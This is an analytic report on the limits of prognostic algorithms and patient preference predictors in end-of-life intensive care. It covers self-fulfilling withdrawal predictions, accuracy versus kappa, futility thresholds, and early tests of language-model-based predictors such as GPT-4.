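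The results for brain scans are more modest. After a cardiac arrest the brain can swell, which reduces the contrast between grey and white matter on a CT scan. *Prognostic value of machine learning for brain computed tomography* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of three ways to use this contrast for prognosis. Machine learning had an AUC of 0.813, against 0.755 when doctors measured the contrast by hand. Software that simply calculated the grey-to-white ratio did about as well as machine learning, at 0.832. The gain over hand measurement seems to come mainly from measuring consistently, though only three of the studies tested machine learning.

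EEG results are more promising but need more outside testing. *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?*, a review, describes a neural network that, 12 hours after cardiac arrest, identified 58% of the patients who would have poor outcomes, with no false positives. *Prognostic assessment of comatose patients after cardiac arrest* tested a newer, simpler EEG score at only one hospital, where its AUC was above 0.88 at every stage.

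Software can also give false hope. Some unresponsive patients can follow a command in their minds, and researchers look for traces of this in the EEG. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms* (2026) ran ten published methods on recordings made without any study commands. Three of the methods gave false positives in 14% to 23% of patients.

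### How a prediction makes itself true

All these error rates depend on knowing whether patients with a bad forecast would have recovered, and often nobody can know because their life support was withdrawn. When a prediction of death leads to withdrawal and the patient dies as a result, the prediction is a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* reports that in two Dutch trauma centres, 71% of hospital deaths after a brain injury followed the withdrawal of life support. *Burying our mistakes* cites studies in which doctors' decisions to limit treatment correlated strongly with their predictions that the patient would probably die.

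Suppose 1,000 patients are in a coma, and 100 of them would recover if treatment continued. A test correctly flags 540 of the 900 who would not recover, but wrongly flags 2 of the 100 who would. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 542 flagged patients, all of them die, including the 2 who would have recovered.

| | Treatment continues for everyone | Doctors withdraw treatment from flagged patients |
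|---|---|---|
| Flagged, recover | 2 | 0 |
| Flagged, do not recover | 540 | 542 |
| Not flagged, recover | 98 | 98 |
| Not flagged, do not recover | 360 | 360 |
| False-positive rate in the records | 2 of 100 (2%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |

The two errors appear in the records as correct predictions. By most standards this is a good test, since a flagged patient had only a 0.4% chance of recovery. But nobody could tell from the records whether a test was this good or much worse. If it wrongly flagged 20 of the 100 instead of 2, doctors would withdraw treatment from 560 patients, all 560 would die, and the false-positive rate would again appear to be zero.

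*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. In the example, the test changed the outcome for 2 patients. The other 540 would not have recovered anyway, but no one could confirm this once life support was withdrawn.

A model that developers retrain on such records can get worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Similar patients therefore never get the machine, and they die. When the developers update the model with these deaths, the estimate falls to 0%. If artificial lungs have improved, the hospital's records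 won't show whether they could now help these patients, because none of them receive one.

There is some evidence that self-fulfilling prophecies are a limited problem for the tests doctors already use after a cardiac arrest. Benghanem and colleagues point out that the tests performed about as well in countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support, so such prophecies probably can't explain most of the tests' accuracy. They are also less of a concern for the Korean model, because doctors withdrew life support from only about 2.7% of patients in that registry, so few of the deaths in the training data followed withdrawal. The Taiwanese registry did not record withdrawal systematically, which makes the outside test harder to interpret. Doctors who think a patient has no chance may also treat less intensively without formally withdrawing anything.

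### Patients who might have recovered

Nobody can observe what would have happened if treatment had continued, so researchers have tried to estimate it. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. They asked 38 international experts to review the 1,431 patients whose natural outcome was uncertain. Three or four experts reviewed each case, including scans and EEGs, and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive with continued treatment.

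| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | All experts thought it was this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The median estimated chance of recovery was below 1%, so the first figure does not mean that 64% of these patients would have recovered. The paper's summary describes all 1,431 as having died after life support was limited or withdrawn, but 564 of them died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included the 564 because doctors might have held back some treatments.

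The experts had some ability to judge who could recover. The researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without disclosing the outcome, and every estimate for them was above 25%. But in the other cases the experts knew that the patient had died, and they had gained their expertise in hospitals where withdrawal hides mistakes, so their estimates may be too low. The disagreement between them is perhaps the more useful finding. In almost half the cases, some experts put the chance below 1% and others at 1% or above, so what a family hears may depend on which doctor is on duty.

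The evidence on brain injury points to a larger loss. *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders et al., 2024) used data from TRACK-TBI, which followed patients from 18 American trauma centres for a year after injury. The study matched patients whose life support was withdrawn with similar patients whose treatment continued. More than 40% of the second group recovered at least some independence, and few were in a vegetative state six months after the injury.

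This method compares real outcomes, which the expert reviews could not do, but its results depend on how well the patients are matched. *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* lists the strongest known predictors of withdrawal in TRACK-TBI, including age, movement on the first day, complications and the damage visible on a CT scan. Researchers can match patients on these, but not on what a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down, or on what a patient had told his family. The patients most certain to have treatment withdrawn also have few counterparts whose treatment continued, so the 40% doesn't apply to everyone who died after withdrawal. It is still far too high to dismiss, and doctors should be slower to predict a hopeless outcome in the first days after a brain injury.

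### Accurate models that do harm

A model that stays accurate in use can still be unsafe, though developers often assume otherwise. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved this, at least in a simplified setting with one treatment, two kinds of patient and a previous policy of treating everybody alike.

Suppose a model correctly gives one group of 100 patients on life support a 50% chance of recovery and another group of 100 a 10% chance, for an AUC of 0.74. The hospital then starts withdrawing treatment from the second group. The ten patients in that group who would have recovered now die, while outcomes in the first group stay the same. Because the two groups' outcomes now differ more, the AUC rises to 0.83. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

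A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model gives the second group a 10% chance of recovery and nobody in it recovers. But a developer might treat this as an error and lower the forecast to zero, as in the artificial-lung example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated before and after doctors use it to choose treatment, using it cannot have improved anyone's outcome. Either doctors changed no one's treatment, or they changed it only for patients on whom it had no effect.

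Their preferred solution is a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares patients' outcomes. SUPPORT was a trial of this general kind. But survival alone would be a poor measure of success for decisions about withdrawal. The ten patients in the example lost a chance of recovery, which van Amsterdam and colleagues would call harm, but some of them might have refused weeks on a ventilator for a 10% chance.

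### Futility and the chance worth taking

Doctors sometimes call treatment futile, meaning that it can't achieve a worthwhile aim. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several uses of the word. Treatment may be very unlikely to work, or it may work but leave the patient in a condition they would not value. Doctors may also call treatment futile because its benefit is too small to justify the cost. This is rationing, although doctors do not always tell families so.

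Better forecasts would help most with the first kind of dispute. If a son believes his father has an even chance of recovery and the doctors believe the chance is 1%, a reliable estimate might settle the dispute. Prince and colleagues also suggest that software could set out where the two sides agree and whether they differ over facts or values. They want doctors or courts to keep final responsibility, and accept that an algorithm can't determine what chance of recovery is too small to justify continuing life support.

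Simple arithmetic shows why it can't. Let b be how much better recovery would be for the patient than dying now. Let c be how much worse it would be to go through more treatment and still not recover. If p is the chance of recovery, continuing is worthwhile when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, or in other words when:

p > c / (b + c)

A man who fears failed treatment a hundredth as much as he values recovery should continue treatment if his chance of recovery is above about 1%. If he fears it a tenth as much, the threshold is about 9%, and if he fears it equally, 50%. The model estimates the chance of recovery but not how much a patient values recovery or fears failed treatment, which differs from one person to another. A hospital that declares treatment futile below 1% has in effect chosen one ratio of fear to value for everybody. Prince and colleagues call such thresholds arbitrary,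 and note that a person may reasonably want a treatment with very little chance of success when the alternative is certain death.

Researchers also make a value judgement before anyone sets a threshold, when they decide what counts as recovery. Bamodu and colleagues counted patients who were conscious but severely disabled as having an unfavourable outcome, as most recent studies do. Elmer and colleagues counted conscious patients who depended on others as having a good outcome, partly because many improve after leaving hospital. The 89 patients in Taiwan who had an unfavourable outcome after a very low forecast may therefore include some who woke, and whether that would have been good enough depends on each patient's wishes.

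Prince and colleagues recognise that self-fulfilling prophecies could get worse if models are trained on the results of their own advice, and they propose giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would keep the 542 deaths in the invented example from being counted as proof, but it would not recover the missing information, because the other 458 patients provide no evidence of how often the test wrongly flags someone. Their other suggestion, to use patients whose treatment continued despite a bad forecast, is better, though there may be few such patients and they may differ from the rest.

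### Waiting, combining tests and reporting uncertainty

Waiting is the simplest protection against a wrong forecast. In Elmer's study, doctors who withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook did so a median of 76 hours after the cardiac arrest, and in a quarter of cases within 37 hours. Patients who recovered took a median of 47 hours to wake, and a quarter of them took more than 91 hours. Sedatives, kidney failure and older age can all delay waking. Benghanem and colleagues cite patients who woke 12 to 25 days after the arrest, though good recoveries after two weeks are rare.

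Waiting keeps the patient on machines longer, and the patient may survive without regaining consciousness, as Karen Quinlan did. Some tests also become less useful with time. In one large study, a flat or nearly flat EEG identified 47% of patients with poor outcomes at 12 hours but only 22% at 36 hours, because the pattern tends to fade even in patients who never recover. In the first hours, though, an EEG may be flat in someone who soon wakes. Benghanem and colleagues therefore recommend recording one from 24 hours and repeating it at 48 to 72 hours if the patient has not improved. MRI scans work best between the second and seventh days.

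Combining tests reduces errors if the tests do not fail for the same reason. If two tests each wrongly predict a poor outcome for 5% of the patients who would recover, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong for only 1 in 400 of those patients. But heavy sedation can flatten the EEG and suppress reflexes at the same time, so doctors must rule it out first. The number of tests required is partly a choice about which error to risk. *A Critical Review on Misleading Evidence in Cardiac Arrest Trials* compares the European rule, under which two signs make a poor outcome "likely", with the German Society of Neurology's, which requires three signs before doctors call the situation futile.

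Stricter rules leave more patients without a clear prognosis. *The neurological phoenix* reports that the 2025 European guidelines now formally recognise this group and call for longer observation. In the hospital records that *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* examined, however, doctors had limited treatment early for about a third of patients with an indeterminate prognosis.

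Doctors can also be more open about how much they don't know. Even an error rate of 0% may come from very few patients. For one of the flat EEG patterns in the European checklist, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 23.1%. As a rule of thumb, researchers need to find no errors among about 300 patients who recovered before they can be confident that the true error rate is below 1%. A forecast should include its range, the definition of recovery it uses, and the share of deaths in the data that followed withdrawal of life support.

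Suppose that on the fifth day the 61-year-old man has a high enolase level but none of the other five signs. Under the European guidelines, his outlook is indeterminate. If the Korean model had given him less than a 5% chance of recovery, his doctors could tell his wife and son that one of 90 such patients in Taiwan recovered well, and that the true rate might be as high as 6 in 100. They could add that the other 89 may include people who woke but needed constant care. They could then propose a time-limited trial and repeat the EEG and scan before it ends.

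## Predicting what the patient would have chosen

The wife of the 61-year-old man can learn from a forecast how likely he is to wake, and in what condition. Under substituted judgment, she then has to work out whether he would have accepted that condition, and his son disagrees with her. Researchers have measured how often relatives get such questions right, and have proposed two kinds of algorithm that might do better. A population predictor, often called a PPP or P3, uses what similar people say they would want, while a personalised predictor, or P4, uses the patient's own words, records or answers.

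### How often relatives are right

The usual estimate is that surrogates correctly predict a patient's choice about 68% of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) takes this figure from a 2006 review of 16 studies, totalling 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates.

In these studies, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to people who still have capacity and ask which treatments they would want. Separately, they ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers. The surrogate's accuracy is the share of predictions that match. In one scenario, people imagine that a major stroke has left them in a coma and on a ventilator, and that after a few months their doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. They then say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops. The review covered 151 scenarios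 and 19,526 pairs of answers, and more than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about patients with impaired thinking, gives a similar median of 71%. Half the results lay between 64% and 75%, but they ranged from 33% to 100%, so the median is a poor guide to how accurately a particular wife would answer a particular question.

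The obvious ways to improve these predictions have mostly failed. Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and that discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not help. Several studies found doctors even less accurate than surrogates. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such discussions seemed only to make surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know. The dementia review includes two slightly more encouraging results. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and in a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. These studies are small, but they suggest that the kind of conversation may matter.

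Even when surrogates err, they have usually considered the patient's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some errors may also come from different attitudes to risk. A wife may know that her husband dreads dependence and still accept a greater risk of it for him than he would have accepted himself.

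### What an accuracy figure hides

People who favour predictors tend to describe surrogates as barely better than chance, and Prince and colleagues call them no better than chance. That understates surrogates' accuracy if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But a coin toss is a poor comparison, because most people give the same answer to many of these questions.

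*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study in which 200 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about a hypothetical stroke. In one scenario, 195 of the 200 patients chose a clot-dissolving drug over no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96% of the patients' choices correctly but identified only one of the five refusals. Predicting that every patient would want the drug would have been correct for 97.5% of them.

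Researchers correct for lopsided answers with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when the two sides always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance, given how often each says yes. In the clot-drug scenario, patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so about 95.1% of their answers would have matched by chance, and kappa was only 0.18. In another scenario it was −0.02. Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time over all four scenarios, but that figure greatly overstates how well they predicted patients' choices because it includes matches expected by chance.

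An accuracy figure also does not show which mistakes were made. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients who lack capacity, 650 would want treatment to continue and 350 would not. A person or machine predicts correctly for 70% of them, and the doctors follow every prediction. The 300 errors might divide evenly between stopping wanted treatment and continuing unwanted treatment, or the predictor might lean towards treatment. The last column shows the result of assuming that every patient wants treatment.

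| | Errors divide evenly | Predictor leans towards treatment | Always guess "treat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 700 | 650 |
| Treated against their wishes | 150 | 250 | 350 |
| Allowed to die against their wishes | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| Predicted to refuse treatment | 350 | 150 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0 |

The two predictors are equally accurate, but one leads to three times as many deaths against patients' wishes as the other. Kappa is actually higher for the predictor that causes more of these deaths. For a family, the most useful number may be how often a prediction that the patient would refuse treatment is right. When the errors divide evenly, 150 of the 350 patients predicted to refuse wanted treatment, so the prediction is right only 57% of the time. When more of the errors are towards treatment, it is right 67% of the time.

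Always guessing "treat" takes no skill and is only five percentage points less accurate than the predictor. Whether the predictor is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let w be how many times worse it is to die against one's wishes than to be treated against them. The total harm per 1,000 patients is then 150 + 150w if the predictor's errors divide evenly, 250 + 50w if it leans towards treatment, and 350 if everyone is treated. A predictor that leans towards treatment does less harm than treating everyone only if w is below 2, and one whose errors divide evenly does less harm only if w is below about 1.3.

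Ahmad, who wants developers to treat a wrong recommendation against resuscitation as the worse error, might well set w higher than that. Ahmad would then have to prefer treating everyone to using either predictor. But w varies between patients. Shalowitz and colleagues cite research in which most Americans considered being permanently in a coma, or permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate, as bad as death or worse. For someone who feels that way, years of unwanted treatment may be the worse error.

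### Building a predictor from other people's answers

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues built a very crude population predictor using only published polls. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and refuse it otherwise. The polls included a national survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

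They then tried the rule on scenarios from the earlier surrogate studies. It matched the patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, and the surrogates did in 78.4%. So a rule with no information about the individual did as well as people who had often known the patient for decades. The scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68%. Shalowitz and colleagues had left out scenarios that ended in states of health the polls did not cover. Many of the rest gave no percentages, so the researchers treated a prospect described in negative terms as one the patient would refuse.

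The rule makes the same prediction for everyone with the same prognosis. If the 61-year-old man has a few percent chance of thinking and communicating again, it predicts that he would want to stay on the ventilator, whatever his wife says about him. In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) describe how to build a predictor that accounts for personal characteristics.

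Researchers would begin by surveying a representative sample of adults in a country or region. Rid and Wendler expect the questionnaire to have 110 to 130 questions. Most are about the respondent, including age, education, religion, health, mood, attitude to death and any experience of people who lack capacity. Six concern general goals, such as whether to prolong life even if its quality suffers. The rest ask about treatment in 10 to 20 scenarios, each of which specifies:

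- how severely the patient's thinking is impaired before treatment
- how burdensome and risky the treatment is
- what condition the patient might end up in
- how likely each of those outcomes is
- how long each would last

A respondent might have to imagine being unconscious and facing a long course of intensive treatment. The treatment offers a good chance of returning to good health for a normal lifespan, a low chance of surviving in poor condition for 6 to 12 months, and a slight chance of death. The alternative is palliative care and certain death. Respondents say whether they would want the treatment and how strongly they feel about it. These details could be combined into millions of scenarios, so researchers would have to choose those most common or most difficult in practice.

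Statisticians would then work out how the characteristics relate to the answers. Rid and Wendler leave the method open, but the simplest version would weight characteristics much as APACHE II weights medical measurements. A clinician would enter the patient's characteristics and medical situation and get the probability that the patient would want treatment.

Rid and Wendler had reason to expect that predictions based on age, sex and education would be more accurate than surrogates. In an earlier study of 401 people, the group's average preferences predicted individuals' choices as accurately as their chosen surrogates did, and Rid and Wendler reasoned that taking account of these characteristics would improve the predictions. In research on other kinds of judgement, formulas have equalled experts in about 40% of comparisons and beaten them in the other 60%. But it remains a hypothesis that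 such predictions would beat surrogates at identifying patients' wishes, and it would be wrong if people of the same age, sex and education disagreed about life support nearly as much as everyone else does.

Some of the difficulties are practical. Clinicians may not know whether to class a patient's impairment as moderate or severe, or a treatment as burdensome or only moderately so. Relatives have to supply much of the information about the patient, and they may project their own religious views onto him or not know how much he feared a drawn-out death. Recruiting people for the surveys is perhaps the hardest problem. A predictor is most useful for people who never discussed their wishes, but if those people also refuse to take part in surveys about death, the data won't represent them.

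Critics also doubt that anyone can respect an individual's autonomy by relying on group statistics, even if the predictions were accurate. This objection is one of the main reasons researchers proposed a personalised version.

### Building one from the patient's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a large language model on text written by or about one person. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller collection of text so that its output reflects that collection.

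The easiest material to collect is a patient's emails, blog posts and social media, along with medical records and, with permission, transcripts of conversations with doctors. People could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments during a routine check-up. Others might take part in a discrete choice experiment, in which they repeatedly choose between two options, such as one that offers longer survival and one that offers less disability. Their choices may reveal priorities that they could not easily put into words. If the patient has already lost capacity, relatives and friends could answer for him. Developers could also combine the two kinds of predictor by starting from a model trained on population surveys instead of a general one.

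An answer to a question about ventilators reveals more about a patient's treatment preferences than a shopping history does, so developers would give medical material more weight, for instance by training the model on it more times. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strong and how certain that preference is, and how he would want others to make the decision, including how far to involve his family. Earp and colleagues want patients to choose in advance, where possible, what material developers may use, so that a patient could exclude, for example, social media posts more than a decade old.

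A personalised predictor should have an advantage with people whose wishes differ from those of others like them. A population predictor will nearly always be wrong about them, while a personalised one could pick up the difference if they have written about it. A personalised predictor could also give reasons for its prediction. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes a hypothetical model that cites a 1990 email about a friend's father whom a stroke had left unable to communicate. The man who wrote it added that he would not want anyone to prolong his own life in such a state. The man's wife could read the email and judge whether he still felt that way. Language models can make things up, so somebody would have to confirm that the email existed.

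Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two critics of the proposal, warned that a fine-tuned model may default to the most common view in its original training data. The family would receive an average opinion presented as the patient's own, and this might be hard to detect for patients who wrote little about illness. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* replies that this is a technical problem, since developers can control how strongly the new material affects the model, and that only testing will settle it. Earp and colleagues themselves raise the related concern that language models write just as confidently when they have little information, so a predictor would need to calculate and report its uncertainty.

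When Earp and colleagues made their proposal, the evidence was indirect. Language models had predicted people's film ratings and survey answers, and models fine-tuned on philosophers' writings had imitated their arguments. Earp and colleagues admitted that it was "no small leap" from film ratings to decisions about life and death. But they thought a predictor would be useful if it were somewhat more accurate than surrogates, whose accuracy they put at around chance. If surrogates are right about 70% of the time, a useful predictor would have to be considerably more accurate than they assumed.

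### The tests so far

The largest test, reported in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used existing data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. Starke, who had by then built a predictor himself, worked with colleagues to try to predict whether each participant would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained three models: one on demographic data alone, one on data that hospitals are likely to have in their electronic records, and a personalised one on richer information about the individual's preferences.

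The researchers measured accuracy by fivefold cross-validation. They split the participants into five groups, trained a model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test, so no model was tested on answers it had learned from. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

The comparison with partners is the strongest part of this study because it concerns the same people and the same question. It is striking that the demographic model also beat the partners, since it used no information about the person's values. But 70.6% is no better than the median for surrogates in the dementia review, and it should also be compared with the score from always guessing the majority answer. If 65% of the participants wanted resuscitation, that guess would have scored 65%. All the participants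 also came from one country and one survey, so the models still need testing on outside data. The Korean prognostic model was less accurate when it was tested in Taiwan. A question about resuscitation is also simpler than the decision facing the man's family, who must weigh months of treatment against several possible outcomes.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions, choosing each time between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost to the patient. GPT-4 received 28 of each patient's answers and predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5% of the time, and 69.9% when the researchers chose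 the 28 at random.

With only five sample answers, GPT-4 was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With ten it reached 64%, and further answers brought diminishing returns. A short questionnaire might therefore capture much of what a model of this kind can learn. GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more obviously, so it was least reliable on close choices, where a family most needs help. In a follow-up study, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the 70% came from data in which patients' preferences were much alike, and that it remained unclear whether language models could predict how one person's choices differ from another's. This is a more basic limitation, because predicting those differences is the whole point of a personalised predictor. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may do better.

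The much higher figure from Singapore, 86.7%, is not comparable because it measures how often people agreed with a system's recommendation after reading it. Sim and colleagues asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train a prototype based on GPT-4o, a later model. Participants chose the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with relatives in dispute. In each, they chose for or against resuscitation, read the system's recommendation and reasoning, and then said whether they agreed with the recommendation. They agreed in 65 of 75 cases.

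In nine of those 65 cases, the participant had chosen the opposite before seeing the recommendation, so only 56 of the 75 recommendations (75%) matched the participant's original choice. Agreement after seeing a recommendation is weaker evidence because the recommendation can change the person's mind. Some participants may have noticed a consideration they had missed, and others may have been swayed by a fluent argument, but the agreement figure counts both as successes. A patient in a coma cannot be persuaded, so the system should be tested on whether it can predict choices it has not influenced.

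Even the 75% match rate depended heavily on the scenarios. Participants mostly wanted resuscitation when the outlook was fairly good and refused it when they imagined advanced decline. A fixed rule of accepting resuscitation in the first two scenarios and refusing it in the last three would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, three fewer than the system. With so few participants, that difference could easily be luck. Sim and colleagues designed the workshops mainly to explore what role people would want such a system to play, and they are useful for that. But the university in Singapore that is now extending the prototype cites the higher figure as an early result in NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*.

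### Checking a prediction that nobody can confirm

In all these tests, somebody could say what the right answer was, but nobody can at the bedside. If doctors withdraw treatment, the patient dies, and if they continue, he may never regain capacity. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that even a patient who recovers may not give the answer he would have given before, because serious illness can change what people value.

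This problem is harder to solve than the self-fulfilling prophecies that affect prognosis. If hospitals continued treatment for everybody, they would eventually learn which forecasts of death had been wrong, but they could not check predictions of patients' wishes in the same way, because many survivors would be unable to say what they would have chosen and others would have changed their minds.

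The errors that come to light would also be a biased sample. Only patients kept alive against their wishes could ever complain, and only if they recovered enough to do so. In the example of 1,000 patients, the predictor that divides its errors evenly makes 150 mistakes of each kind, so at most 150 of its 300 mistakes could lead to a complaint from the patient. A developer who adjusted the predictor in response to complaints would therefore push it towards predicting refusal, causing more deaths that the patients did not want.

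Researchers have to rely on substitutes, most commonly hypothetical scenarios, which allow a fair comparison because the surrogate and the algorithm face the same questions. But people don't always choose in reality what they choose in a questionnaire, and Earp and colleagues note that they may give answers that make them look good. A healthy person may also find it hard to imagine life with a severe disability. Even if a predictor scored 90% on such questions, its accuracy for real decisions would still be unknown.

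Another substitute is to ask survivors. Kiphuth, Köhrmann and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome*, followed 704 patients from a neurological intensive care unit in Germany and sent out questionnaires a year after their stay. Among patients who had regained independence, 91% agreed in retrospect to their treatment. Agreement depended on how well the patient had recovered, and patients had made no such judgement when they fell ill. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of predictive models, calls this hindsight bias and found no study that had adjusted for it. Relatives also answered for some patients, and those who had died could not answer at all.

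Changes in patients' preferences also limit how accurate predictions can be. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies in which researchers asked 5,711 patients about their goals or preferences at least twice. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed their answer at least once. An earlier review, which Prince and colleagues cite, found that only about 30% of patients changed theirs. The difference may partly reflect how often researchers asked. Among the better studies in the newer review, the share of changed answers was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

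A patient who changes his mind and then changes it back counts as unstable in these figures, so they overstate how often an old answer is out of date on a given day. Even so, if a fifth of patients have changed their minds since they last answered, a predictor that perfectly reproduces those answers will be wrong about that fifth. The studies linked changes to health, mood and understanding of the prognosis, but none linked them to age or sex, so a population predictor cannot use age or sex to tell whose answers are out of date. Ten years of a patient's emails may not help much either if his view changed last month, but a wife who was with him then might know it had.

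The best available test of a predictor would measure patients' preferences close to the moment of decision. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* proposes studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers would record their preferences shortly beforehand, compare them with predictions made only from earlier data, and ask again if the person recovers. Patients awaiting high-risk surgery or living with a progressive disease could take part. People like the 61-year-old man whose heart stopped without warning mostly could not, so researchers would have to assume that a predictor that works for patients who expected to face the decision also works for them.

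## Judging whether an accurate prediction is enough

Suppose a predictor gets 85% of patients' choices right in tests, and relatives get 70%. The wife of the 61-year-old man would then have good reason to look at its prediction, but that alone would not mean she should follow it. Wilkinson and colleagues divide substituted judgment into a factual question (what the patient would have decided) and a moral claim (that others ought to decide the same way). Greater accuracy helps only with the factual question. Some critics deny that a prediction carries the moral weight of a patient's own choice, and others doubt that the 85% would mean what it appears to mean.

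### Statistics and reasons

In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares population predictors to statistical sentencing. A judge should consider what disposes this offender to reoffend, not how often people of the same race do. Likewise, Sharadin argues, a decision about resuscitation should rest on what disposes this patient to want or refuse it. He has also used a standard puzzle from legal theory, in which one company owns 99% of the blue buses in a town and a blue bus kills a pedestrian. Many legal scholars would not hold the company liable on that figure alone.

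Stephen John, another critic, objects that a fact can predict a choice without being a reason for it. His example is Jane, who is elderly and an observant Catholic. Her age and her religion may both help to predict what she would want, but she might regard only her religion as a reason.

Defenders of population predictors reply that the algorithm treats age as evidence of what Jane would choose, not as a reason for her choice. They imagine a surrogate who can raise a predictor's accuracy from 55% to 75% by entering the patient's birthplace, which she disliked and did not want anyone to consider. Leaving it out would respect her wish about how the decision is made, but would make the wrong treatment much more likely. They argue that the treatment, unlike the surrogate's reasoning, happens to her and becomes part of her life. Sharadin's analogy is also imperfect, because an offender may want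 the judge to ignore an unfavourable statistic, while most patients presumably want the prediction to be right.

Their answer to the bus puzzle is less convincing for life support. They say that courts distrust bare statistics partly because someone is using them to overturn a presumption, such as innocence, and that there is usually no presumption to overturn when the best treatment is unclear. But the Florida court in the Schiavo case said that the default must favour life, and Missouri required clear and convincing evidence of Nancy Cruzan's wishes. Where such a presumption holds, what other men of 61 say they want is a poor ground for stopping a ventilator. The statistic is easier to defend as one piece of evidence among several, which the man's wife can outweigh with something she knows about him. It is also easier to defend for patients with no relatives and no recorded wishes, since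 there is no better evidence to use.

### Reading the evidence or predicting from it

Earp and his co-authors designed the personalised predictor partly to meet this objection, because it would work from the patient's own words. Marchegiani argues that such a predictor is always either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient left words that bear on the decision, the family should read them. If not, the model still produces an answer by filling the gap with patterns from its general training data, and the family would in effect be using a population predictor without being able to tell.

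In Marchegiani's example, a car crash has left Alice unconscious and brain-damaged, and she would be paralysed for life if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier she had messaged a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine. A model trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the prediction would leave out the date of the remark, the friend she made it to and the long, serious conversation around it.

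Suppose that Alice had spent most of her life in a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin. She had recently confided her doubts to a friend, but kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. Training gives more weight to whatever she said most often, so the model's prediction would probably reflect the view she was abandoning.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, which appeared a month before Marchegiani's paper, suggests a solution. It proposes that a predictor could infer the underlying structure of a patient's preferences from far more material than any relative could remember. Much of that material would be weak evidence by itself, but it might add up.

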